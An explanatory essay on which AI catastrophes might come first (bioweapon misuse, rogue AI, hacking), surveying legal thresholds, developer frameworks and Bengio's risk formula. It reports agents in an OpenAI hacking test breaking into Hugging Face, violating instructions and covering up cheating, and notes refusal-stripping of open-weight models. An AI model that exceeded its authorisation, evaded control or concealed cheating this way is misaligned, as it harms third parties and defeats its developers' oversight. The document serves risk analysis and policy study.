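# Which AI catastrophes could come first, and what AI would have to be able to do

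## Three kinds of catastrophe and what it means for one to arrive

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause harm on the scale of a pandemic or a major industrial disaster, or help people cause it. These systems are mostly large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Interest in their dangers rose sharply after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. By the end of 2024, three leading developers, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, had each published a policy on which future AI abilities would require them to take stronger precautions. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on catastrophic AI risk in 2025 and 2026.

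AI models do not gain all their abilities at once, so different kinds of catastrophe could come at different times. A government that knew the likely order would know what to guard against soonest. Three kinds of catastrophe could come first. In one, a person uses AI to make a biological weapon. In another, AI systems act against the people who built them. In the third, a single ability such as hacking does great damage before AI can do anything more ambitious.

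### One story for each

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a sealed container of a dozen test tubes into the office building next to the West Wing of the White House. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if properly assembled. Casagrande was there to brief officials, and by his account an AI chatbot had supplied the recipe and offered ideas about how to mount an attack. The story appears in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), a commentary from the American research institute RAND. Because Casagrande was already an expert, his demonstration is weak evidence about what a beginner could do with the same chatbot. But it illustrates the worry about misuse, which is harm that a person intends and uses AI to carry out.

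In July 2026 a group of AI agents (programs in which a model plans and takes many steps by itself) broke into Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been running the agents in an internal test of hacking skill, with reduced safeguards. According to the summary in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), OpenAI's investigation identified an internal research model called IM1 as the principal driver, and found that the agents had worked together, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face without authorisation. This is a small-scale case of rogue AI, in which a system pursues aims that its developers and users did not authorise, and acts against their control. The most extreme form of rogue AI is takeover, in which AI systems lastingly remove humans' power to decide. Some commentators reject the comparison. For example, Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*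 finds little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition, though it accepts that they violated instructions and covered up cheating. The definition used here depends on conduct, so applying it does not require settling whether the agents had volition.

The remaining story, the 2017 NotPetya malware attack, did not involve AI. It did an estimated $10 billion of damage, largely through two hacking tools, EternalBlue and MimiKatz. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) asks what would happen if AI made tools of that quality far too common for defenders to cope with. (He wrote this as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment; he is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) Hacking is a prerequisite capability, meaning one that a greater catastrophe such as a takeover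 would need and that can also do harm by itself. Persuasion and automated AI research are others.

The scenarios overlap. The Hugging Face break-in was both hacking and rogue behaviour, and a person could have directed the same attack. Older classifications avoid some of this overlap because they sort dangers by cause and leave timing aside. The best known, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), has four categories: malicious use, where the cause is intentional; an AI race, where competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems; organisational risks, where the cause is accident; and rogue AIs, where the cause lies inside the system. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) keeps only misuse and misalignment (AI systems that pursue the wrong goals) from that list. It treats races and accidents as amplifiers of every other risk,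 and adds a class of systemic risks, such as mass unemployment, that build up without any one actor intending them. Neither classification was designed to show which disaster comes first, and a cyberattack could fall under almost any of their headings.

### How much harm counts

The lowest figure in common use comes from California's SB 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation). The law concerns "frontier" models, those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by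 evading the control of its developer or user; or by carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

These parts match the three scenarios fairly well, with one gap. A criminal who steers a model step by step through a cyberattack is overseeing it, so the definition, read literally, would exclude the damage, however large.

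Legislators choose the casualty threshold, and they have changed it. An earlier draft before the California State Assembly set it at more than 100 people. New York's original act also used 100, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the versions, records the change to more than 50. The New York State Legislature added that a fall in share values does not count as damage to property, which matters because one bad week on the stock market can erase far more than $1 billion. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a definition that *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls virtually identical.

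Karnofsky's threshold is higher and includes probability. For a danger to justify costly precautions, he looks for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe that costs society more than $100 billion, a substantial likelihood of one that costs more than $10 billion, or both. Other definitions include the number of people killed or affected. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports a study in which two groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked a panel about events that cause more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm. Grey and Segerie call an event catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population,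 some 800 million people, but still allows recovery.

The most severe kind is existential catastrophe, from which humanity could not recover. Extinction is the obvious example, but Hendrycks and colleagues also include a permanent dystopia.

Past events give a sense of the distances involved. None of those below involved AI.

| What counts | Who uses the figure | A past event of that size |
|---|---|---|
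| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | California, New York, Illinois | Tokyo subway attack, 1995: 13 dead, 5,800 seriously injured |
| Over $10 billion in damage | Karnofsky | NotPetya, 2017: about $10 billion, so on the line |
| Over $100 billion in damage | Karnofsky; the MIT study, which also accepts over 1 million deaths | COVID-19: trillions of dollars |
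| Several million deaths | Chin | COVID-19: millions dead |
| About 10% of the world's population affected, with recovery possible | Grey and Segerie | Influenza pandemic of 1918: 50 to 100 million dead |
| No recovery, including extinction | Hendrycks and colleagues | None |

The catastrophe likely to come first differs from row to row. At the legal figure, hacking is a strong candidate, since NotPetya did about ten times the required damage with 2017 technology (if all its costs count as property damage). A crude chemical attack would also qualify. The religious cult Aum Shinrikyo carried out the Tokyo attack with bags of liquid left on trains, and caused a hundred times as many casualties as the legal figure requires.

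Hacking looks much weaker at the $100 billion level. Karnofsky thinks it plausible that a flood of good hacking tools could push damage into the tens of billions of dollars a year, but that is the total for a year of attacks, and he says the case for cyber is probably not as strong as for some of his other risks. A weapon that starts a pandemic could do far more damage because infection spreads without further effort from the attacker. Karnofsky takes the trillions lost to COVID-19 as a guide to what such a weapon could cost. Biology therefore looks stronger than hacking at this level, provided the pathogen is contagious. A pathogen that harmed only the people directly exposed in the attack might meet the legal definition but fall far short of every other figure in the table.

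If the test is extinction, hacking by itself is mostly ruled out, and rogue AI becomes a leading candidate, along with the automated AI research that might quickly produce very powerful systems. Karnofsky calls these dangers speculative and highly debatable, and mentions extinction only as a scenario that others have invoked. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that an engineered pandemic could also threaten humanity's existence, so biology remains a candidate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone claiming a risk of extinction must explain how an AI system could do serious harm and why the precautions might fail, and must also explain how the damage becomes permanent when survivors could still rebuild.

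Two people may therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about which catastrophe comes first, simply because they have different sizes of event in mind.

### When the ability exists, when someone can use it, when people die

"Arrive" is ambiguous too. It can mean the day a model first has the dangerous ability, the day someone or something able to do the harm gets access to it, or the day of the disaster. Chin's analysis marks the first and last. He treats a model's ability to help with weapons as a hazard, the release of a weapon as an event, and the deaths as the consequence. The date of access falls between hazard and event, and developers and governments can do the most to change it.

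The first date is hard to fix because testers have to decide what counts as having the ability. For biological weapons, the usual measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they already had. In Karnofsky's ideal experiment, researchers would recruit determined and reasonably talented people with no deep expertise, give all of them basic equipment, search engines and textbooks, give half of them the model as well, and see how many in each group could produce the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers substitute safe tasks of similar difficulty, such as laboratory work with a pathogen that does not spread between humans. A chatbot that recites what is already in a textbook provides no uplift, even if the conversation looks alarming. California's statute likewise excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially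 similar form from other sources.

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or government requires stronger protections. Karnofsky calls this a "tripwire" and gives the example of a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish the thresholds it uses, but lets the developer set them. A threshold should follow from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how, and through whom, the ability could lead to a particular harm. Karnofsky would pair each threshold with a limit evaluation, the hardest practical test of the ability. A model that fails easier tests is probably well short of the threshold. A model that passes the hardest test might still be harmless in the real world, where attempts can fail in ways they don't in a controlled trial. But no further test could give reassurance,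 so he argues that the developer should act as if the danger were real.

Between ability and access stand safeguards, the measures that stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter what goes in and comes out, watch for suspicious accounts, and protect the model's files from theft. All of this works best when the developer keeps the files and lets customers reach the model only through its own servers. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, judges the full set of measures very strong, though imperfect, in an October 2026 interview, Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*

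Anyone can download, run and alter the files of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot enforce safeguards. Casper estimates that retraining such a model to drop its refusals costs a few thousand dollars at most, and counts about 15,000 models on Hugging Face that users have already "uncensored". Release is also irreversible, because the developer cannot fix or withdraw downloaded copies as it could a model on its own servers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this irreversibility as a reason to test for the worst misuse before release.

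Hacking shows how far apart the first two dates can be. According to Casper, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are well beyond human level at persistent attacks and at finding software flaws. Both models are closed, so the ability exists but safeguards restrict its use. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about six months in general ability, so he expects one with comparable hacking skill by around Christmas 2026. This assumes that hacking skill follows the general trend, which it may not. Anyone who stole a closed model's files or found a way around its refusals would get the ability sooner.

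Restrictions on AI models can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruding agents, outside companies' models refused to help, apparently because their safeguards misclassified the material as an attack. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the team finished the work with GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own machines.

The same incident exposes a weakness in the idea of access. IM1 was an internal model that no criminal could have rented, so the access date had not arrived for misuse. It had arrived for rogue AI, because the model itself did the harm and OpenAI had already set it running on a hacking test. Screening customers does not prevent harm that a model causes without one. In rogue-AI scenarios, the gap between ability and access can shrink to nothing, and a developer may have no period of restricted use in which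 to prepare.

Even with access, a disaster requires someone who wants to do the harm and succeeds at the parts of the work that a chatbot cannot do. Karnofsky points out that few people have the expertise to make a biological weapon, that fewer still would want to, and that controls on materials such as made-to-order DNA could keep the risk down even if AI supplied the expertise. The third date could therefore come years after the second, or never.

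In the October interview, Casper knew of no major biological or chemical attack that terrorists had carried out with AI. However, a researcher who interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, reports in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the group has used leading commercial models since 2023 to make bombs more lethal and to study failed attacks. According to the researcher, none of these cases has yet reached the scale of a mass-casualty catastrophe. The legal definitions would exclude part of this harm because they count casualties from a single incident. An organisation that used AI to kill a few more people in each of a hundred raids could far exceed the figure of 50 without causing a catastrophe under those definitions.

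## The capability thresholds developers have set, and which have been crossed

A capability threshold is usually half of an if-then commitment, in which a developer names an ability and the protections it will have in place if a model gains that ability. The developer also agrees to delay release or further development if the protections are not ready. In an example from Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would release the model only in ways that reliably stopped a determined person from extracting that advice, and would keep its files where terrorists were highly unlikely to get them. A developer that could not do both should not release such a model, or even store it.

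Part of the commitment's appeal is political. People who expect the ability soon can also expect protections soon, while those who think it will never arrive give up little, because until it does, the commitment costs little more than the testing.

It is hard to tell when the "if" has come true. Most tests are easier than the real task, and a model might pass because it has memorised similar questions, or fail because the testers did not try better prompts or extra tools. Developers can allow for this with a buffer, putting protections in place when tests suggest that the ability is near. This is sensible, but it means a developer may announce that a threshold has been crossed before any model can do the dangerous thing.

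### Karnofsky's six candidates

The first company thresholds came with little explanation of how anyone had chosen them. In his December 2024 paper Karnofsky tried to supply the reasoning, starting with five criteria:

- A plausible threat model must connect the ability to harm. If a developer released the model widely without special protections, it would add to the risks that society already faces.
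- The protections must be difficult. If a cheap measure removes the danger, developers should simply adopt it.
- The potential damage must be very high, by the figures of $10 billion and $100 billion given earlier, even after society has reacted. AI-assisted fraud might fail here, because banks would probably respond to early cases with better detection.
- The description must be concrete enough to guide the design of a limit evaluation.
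- The ability might emerge fairly soon.

The last criterion strongly shapes the list. To avoid speculation about AI with unlimited powers, Karnofsky mostly imagines a system with the skills of a human expert that a company can copy and run at scale. He also assumes that it works like a remote employee, writing code, making plans and using the internet, with no physical presence. He therefore deliberately sets most of his thresholds near human level.

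Two of the six concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the basic threshold if it can advise someone with a college education and some time and money, but no deep expertise, as effectively as a human expert could, so that this person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. It reaches the advanced threshold if it can raise several moderately resourced state programmes to at least the level that a well-resourced team of top experts could have reached in 2023. Karnofsky notes that a secret programme might find using AI easier and less risky than recruiting such experts. The advanced threshold would also require stronger protections, since a state could put serious effort into stealing the model.

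Another pair of thresholds concerns hacking. A model crosses the general one if it could bring a moderately resourced state's remote hacking up to the standard of the top intelligence services. It crosses the narrower one if it could dramatically increase the rate at which people find valuable new software flaws and ways to exploit them. For the narrower threshold, Karnofsky drops the comparison with a human expert and envisions a model far beyond the human state of the art in one narrow field.

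A model reaches the persuasion threshold if it dramatically increases the number of people who change their vote, or take some other specific action, per dollar a professional campaign spends. A model reaches the AI research threshold if it can do all the work of the main research teams at a top AI company for a similar total cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress in any other way, compared with the pace of 2022 to 2024.

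Each ability needs its own limit evaluation, meaning the hardest test that is practical to run. For advanced weapons, Karnofsky cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. A modern version would use safe substitute tasks and people like those who staff second-tier weapons programmes. For general hacking, similar people would use the model to attempt very difficult break-ins at consenting organisations. Vulnerability researchers would also get early access to a model, and testers would check whether the researchers found vulnerabilities significantly faster.

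Persuasion is easier to test. An experienced campaigner would design the best AI-based strategy they could, and a randomised trial would compare its cost per changed vote with that of television advertising or canvassing. AI research is harder to test, because some of the work takes months to judge. Karnofsky suggests testing models on tasks from researchers' real jobs and watching whether performance improves faster with new models.

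He calls all this a sketch and thinks further analysis might remove some of the six. The damage estimates are the weakest part, because he has doubts about hacking and gives no figure for a manipulated election.

### What the companies wrote

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed wording and sets two levels for each ability. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires protections before releasing a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

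OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These thresholds are far higher than those in California and New York law. OpenAI has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and acknowledges there that it may define catastrophic risk differently from the document that sets these thresholds.

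The table lists OpenAI's six levels alongside the older wording Karnofsky quotes from Google DeepMind (2024) and Anthropic (2023). OpenAI gives a human comparison for only some levels, so several entries in the last column are inferences.

| Developer and field | Level | What the model must be able to do | Human yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical | High | Give someone with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, to create a known threat | Helping a novice |
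| OpenAI, biological and chemical | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat with no human involved | Taking an expert further, or replacing a skilled team |
| OpenAI, cyber | High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None stated; roughly a competent professional |
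| OpenAI, cyber | Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems with no human involved, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | None stated; the best experts, and probably beyond any one of them in breadth |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | High | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Matching a mid-career professional |
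| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Exceeding the best experts |
| Google DeepMind, biological (2024) | Bio amateur enablement level 1 | Significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats | Helping a novice |
| Anthropic, misuse (2023) | Dangerous capabilities | Substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks | None stated; non-state attackers are the first concern |

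Google DeepMind and OpenAI define their first biology thresholds in nearly the same way, as the ability to help a beginner make a weapon that already exists. Anthropic's early wording was looser. Its 2026 system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, have two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, so it resembles OpenAI's Critical threshold more than OpenAI's High threshold.

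The companies also disagree about which abilities should have a threshold. Google DeepMind later added harmful manipulation to its list, and also has levels for "instrumental reasoning", which cover models that might undermine human control. OpenAI removed its persuasion category in April 2025, saying the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, and now handles them through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

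OpenAI also has no High or Critical level for several abilities that matter most for rogue AI. These include acting for long periods without human direction, surviving and copying itself, hiding its abilities from testers, and undermining its safeguards. OpenAI calls these research categories because it studies them but does not yet consider the threat models or measurements mature enough to set thresholds. It sets thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that such a policy covers only dangers that someone has already named and can measure. This limitation matters more for rogue AI than for biology, where past weapons programmes show what to look for.

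### Which thresholds models have reached

OpenAI has made the clearest series of announcements about these thresholds. In some it reported that a model had met the threshold, while in others it was acting as a precaution because it could not rule that out.

| Date | OpenAI's announcement | Finding or precaution |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent treated as High in biology | Precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High in cyber | Precaution |
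| 7 August 2026 | Critical in cyber not ruled out for Astra, then unreleased | Precaution |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra meets Critical in cyber | Finding |
| 27 October 2026 | Report that GPT-6.1 Terra meets Critical in cyber | Finding |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber rated Critical in cyber | Finding |

OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical as a precaution before it found that the model had reached that level. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 18 August it had "preliminary evidence" that Astra might qualify (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it reported that Astra did qualify, after specialists had tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Those tests resemble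 Karnofsky's limit evaluation for vulnerability discovery more than the question-and-answer tests common in 2024. OpenAI confirmed the rating at the launch on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026).

OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Eight weeks after the finding, it released a second Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers, at half the price of its predecessor and with the protections built for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, built to find and exploit flaws, went only to a small group of vetted customers. The same rating therefore covers both a specialist hacking tool and a cheap model that OpenAI recommends for processing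 invoices. The rating describes what a model can do without safeguards, and gives little idea of what an ordinary customer can get from it.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model had crossed the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. To conclude that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, a developer has to identify something the model still can't do, and by Karnofsky's reasoning this gets harder as models pass the easier tests.

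OpenAI's April 2025 rule was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified protections that met a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified those protections. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. In late October, when Astra was already on sale, Help Net Security was still citing the April 2025 definitions.

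OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back a larger run until 28 August. It then concluded that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a new system of safety reviews at each stage of a model's development and confirmed that the company was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But the April 2025 text contained no Critical standard that an outsider could use to check the decision to proceed.

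### Why these dates say little about the order of the dangers

Biology reached OpenAI's High level about seven months before cyber, but cyber reached the Critical level first. A forecast based on these dates would therefore depend on which level was used.

The definitions of Critical help explain the reversal. To be Critical in cyber, a model must do exceptional work on a computer. To be Critical in biology, it must help an expert create a dangerous new agent, or run a laboratory process from start to finish without people. The gap between High and Critical therefore differs between the two areas, and no common unit exists for comparing them. OpenAI associates Critical biology with the possible deaths of millions, but gives no casualty figure for Critical cyber. The tests for High also use different baselines. The biology test compares a model with the tools of 2021, while the AI research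 test uses researchers' productivity in 2024.

Precaution moves threshold dates earlier, though not necessarily by the same amount for each ability. A company that worries more about biology than about hacking will apply the biology threshold on weaker evidence, so that threshold will appear to be crossed first even if the two abilities advanced together. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported for Bloomberg in December 2025 that the company was planning as though each new model could pose a High risk, two months before it treated one as High in cyber. For Astra, the finding came 25 days after the precaution. For High in biology, the date of the precaution shows only when OpenAI stopped being confident that the ability was absent.

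Developers can also err in the other direction, by finding too late that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models after release. The company also decides by "holistic judgment" whether a model has crossed a threshold, so no fixed score determines when it reaches that decision.

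The companies choose the levels and can change them. In a commentary on Astra, the Dukakis Institute observes that OpenAI set the Critical threshold on its own scale and does the assessing itself, and that no outsider can say whether the threshold matches any other developer's. xAI, which develops the Grok models, included specific capability thresholds in its draft framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's hacking thresholds when it came out in July 2025, and that the final framework, published that August, left the thresholds out. A list of crossings compiled from final frameworks would therefore omit this one.

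A danger without a threshold cannot appear in the table. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was rogue behaviour that damaged a company, but no row marks the arrival of rogue AI because OpenAI had set no High or Critical level for it. (Its High level in cyber does require protections against misaligned models in large-scale internal use.) Persuasion is missing for a similar reason. The absence of these dangers from the table therefore doesn't show that they haven't arrived.

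### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed independent assessment of these documents in December 2025, for the research organisation SaferAI. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that the low scores are not simply due to an impossible standard.

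Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for setting quantitative thresholds, and most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift counts as meaningful. All twelve scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept. OpenAI, for example, partly defines severe harm in numbers but does not say what probability of such harm would be too high. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around a model's refusals.

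The researchers also found clauses that let a company weaken its response to a threshold depending on what its competitors have already done. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic had a similar clause. Meta's test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so after one company released a model, the next company's equally capable model might no longer count.

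The researchers scored what companies had promised in their frameworks, not what they did, and gave credit for having a process without testing whether it was any good. Company rankings also depend on the method. Meta scored 21% here but 5% from AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices. SaferAI had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. The Anthropic policy they scored, which ranked highest, is no longer in force. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026, a few months after the assessment. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the new version dropped the promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, which is the central promise of an if-then commitment.

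A shared scale would fix some of this. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, describes an OpenAI proposal for common limits. Each company would show that its safeguards are adequate before a model passes the next limit. The main measure would be perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also measures general ability, so two companies could agree on when a model passed a limit and still not know whether it had become more dangerous in biology, in hacking or in neither.

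## Does every catastrophe require AI that surpasses humans?

A shared limit on general ability would make more sense if every catastrophe needed roughly the same amount of it. One argument for thinking so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have had laboratories, computers and grudges for decades, and ordinary human ability has not produced these catastrophes.
2. AI adds to the danger only if it can do more than people already can.
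3. AI that surpasses humans is therefore a condition that misuse and rogue AI share.

If every AI catastrophe requires AI that surpasses humans, anyone who thinks such AI is decades away can put off worrying about all of them.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the size of the event. At California's figures it is false, because the NotPetya attack and the Tokyo subway attack both exceeded them without AI. It is also false for governments at much higher figures, since wars and genocides have killed millions. It is most plausible for individuals and small groups, and for the very largest disasters. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who chairs an international scientific report on AI safety, makes this narrower claim in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a blog post from May 2023. He argues that humanity has survived hatred and psychosis because they are somewhat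 rare and individuals generally lack the means to destroy it. If an AI model supplied the means, the only remaining protection would be the rarity of people who would use them. The model could do this without surpassing the experts who already have the means.

### Bengio's formula

Bengio's June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* calls an AI "superhuman" if it outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks. A superhuman AI is also "superdangerous" if it would pose a significant threat to humanity once it had goals that could lead to catastrophe. Skills that could make a superhuman AI superdangerous include strategic reasoning, persuasion, hacking and inventing new technologies.

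Bengio then asks readers to put a probability on each of four statements, all of which assume that society and its regulations do not change in any relevant way:

- **A:** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company could afford.
- **B:** If A is true, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
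- **C:** If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
- **D:** Even if A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will protect us from catastrophe.

B is misuse, and C is a route to rogue AI. (Bengio uses "rogue" for both.) His estimate of the risk is:

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

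The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. It equals 1 minus the chance that neither happens, which is (1 − PB) × (1 − PC). The last part is the chance that the defences fail.

Suppose, with invented figures, that PA is 0.5, PB is 0.4, PC is 0.3 and PD is 0.8. The chance that neither B nor C happens is 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42, so the chance of at least one is 0.58. The defences fail with probability 0.2. The overall risk is 0.5 × 0.58 × 0.2 = 0.058, or about 6%.

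The middle step treats B and C as independent, but they probably aren't, since lax control over who can use such systems would make both more likely. This assumption has a limited effect on the answer, which would fall to 0.04 if C happened only when B did and rise to 0.07 if the two never happened together.

Disagreement among experts matters more. Bengio recommends calculating the product for each set of beliefs and then averaging the results. Suppose one expert sets PA at 0.9 and PD at 0.65, while another sets them at 0.1 and 0.95. Their average beliefs match the example above, but their two answers average about 0.093 because the first expert is more worried about both steps.

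B and C also depend on how many people have access, because they are claims about what *someone on Earth* will do. Bengio notes that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost the same factor. In the example, if everyone with access is equally likely to cause trouble and acts independently, the 0.58 falls to about 0.0009 and the overall risk falls to less than one in 10,000.

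### What the formula leaves out

Both routes to disaster require A, as in the argument about a common precondition, so the formula covers only catastrophes that happen when A is true. A complete estimate would add (1 − PA) × Q, where Q is the chance of an AI catastrophe if A is false.

If Q is 0.05, the extra term in the example is 0.025, and the total rises from 0.058 to 0.083. Leaving this term out matters most to people who doubt that superhuman AI is coming. Someone who sets PA at 0.1 and keeps the other figures gets a risk of about 0.012 from Bengio's formula. The extra term would add 0.045, nearly four times that risk.

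Bengio designed his poll to estimate the risk from what he calls rogue AI, so it didn't need to cover other kinds of AI catastrophe, and its result doesn't measure the risk of all of them. His later work suggests that he would agree. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), he lists "destructive chaos from weak actors" and the concentration of power among strong ones as separate categories from loss of control. The international report that he led in 2026 also describes dangers from systems that already exist. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, the report warns that attackers increasingly use AI in real cyberattacks and that AI's scientific abilities have increased the threat of new biological weapons. These developments are not yet catastrophes, but they are reasons to doubt that Q is zero.

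A also depends on both ability and price. It would be false if a superhuman system existed but only a giant company could afford to build one. That company could still lose control of its system, so even rogue AI does not require A as worded.

The formula can also err in the other direction. An AI might be superhuman at a vast array of tasks but have no particular talent for biology or hacking, and so fail at the terrible thing someone asked it to do. Statements A, B and C all allow this. Anyone answering the poll would have to include such failures in PD, although D mentions only our defences. The term "superdangerous" would exclude these harmless cases, but Bengio does not use it in the four statements.

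### Five meanings of "surpass"

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "surpass humans," which people use in at least five senses. The scenarios do not all require AI to surpass humans in the same sense.

| What the AI must do | Whom it is compared with | Where this sense matters |
|---|---|---|
| Exceed what the user could do unaided | The same person without the model | Every kind of misuse, though a small improvement may do little harm |
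| Match a scarce expert | A specialist whom most people could not hire | A beginner making a known biological weapon; a modest state weapons programme catching up with the best |
| Exceed the best humans in one field | The leading specialists | A flood of newly discovered software flaws that defenders cannot fix in time |
| Exceed most humans in most fields | A typical skilled adult | Closest to Bengio's statement A; no scenario strictly requires it |
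| Exceed organised humanity | Governments, armies and companies working together | Takeover |

A model only has to surpass the person using it to provide uplift. A fraudster who writes poor English gains from a model that writes as well as a bank clerk, even though millions of people write just as well. Experts are much rarer than good writers, so a model that can replace an expert adviser gives most people advice they could not otherwise get, even if it is no better than the expert.

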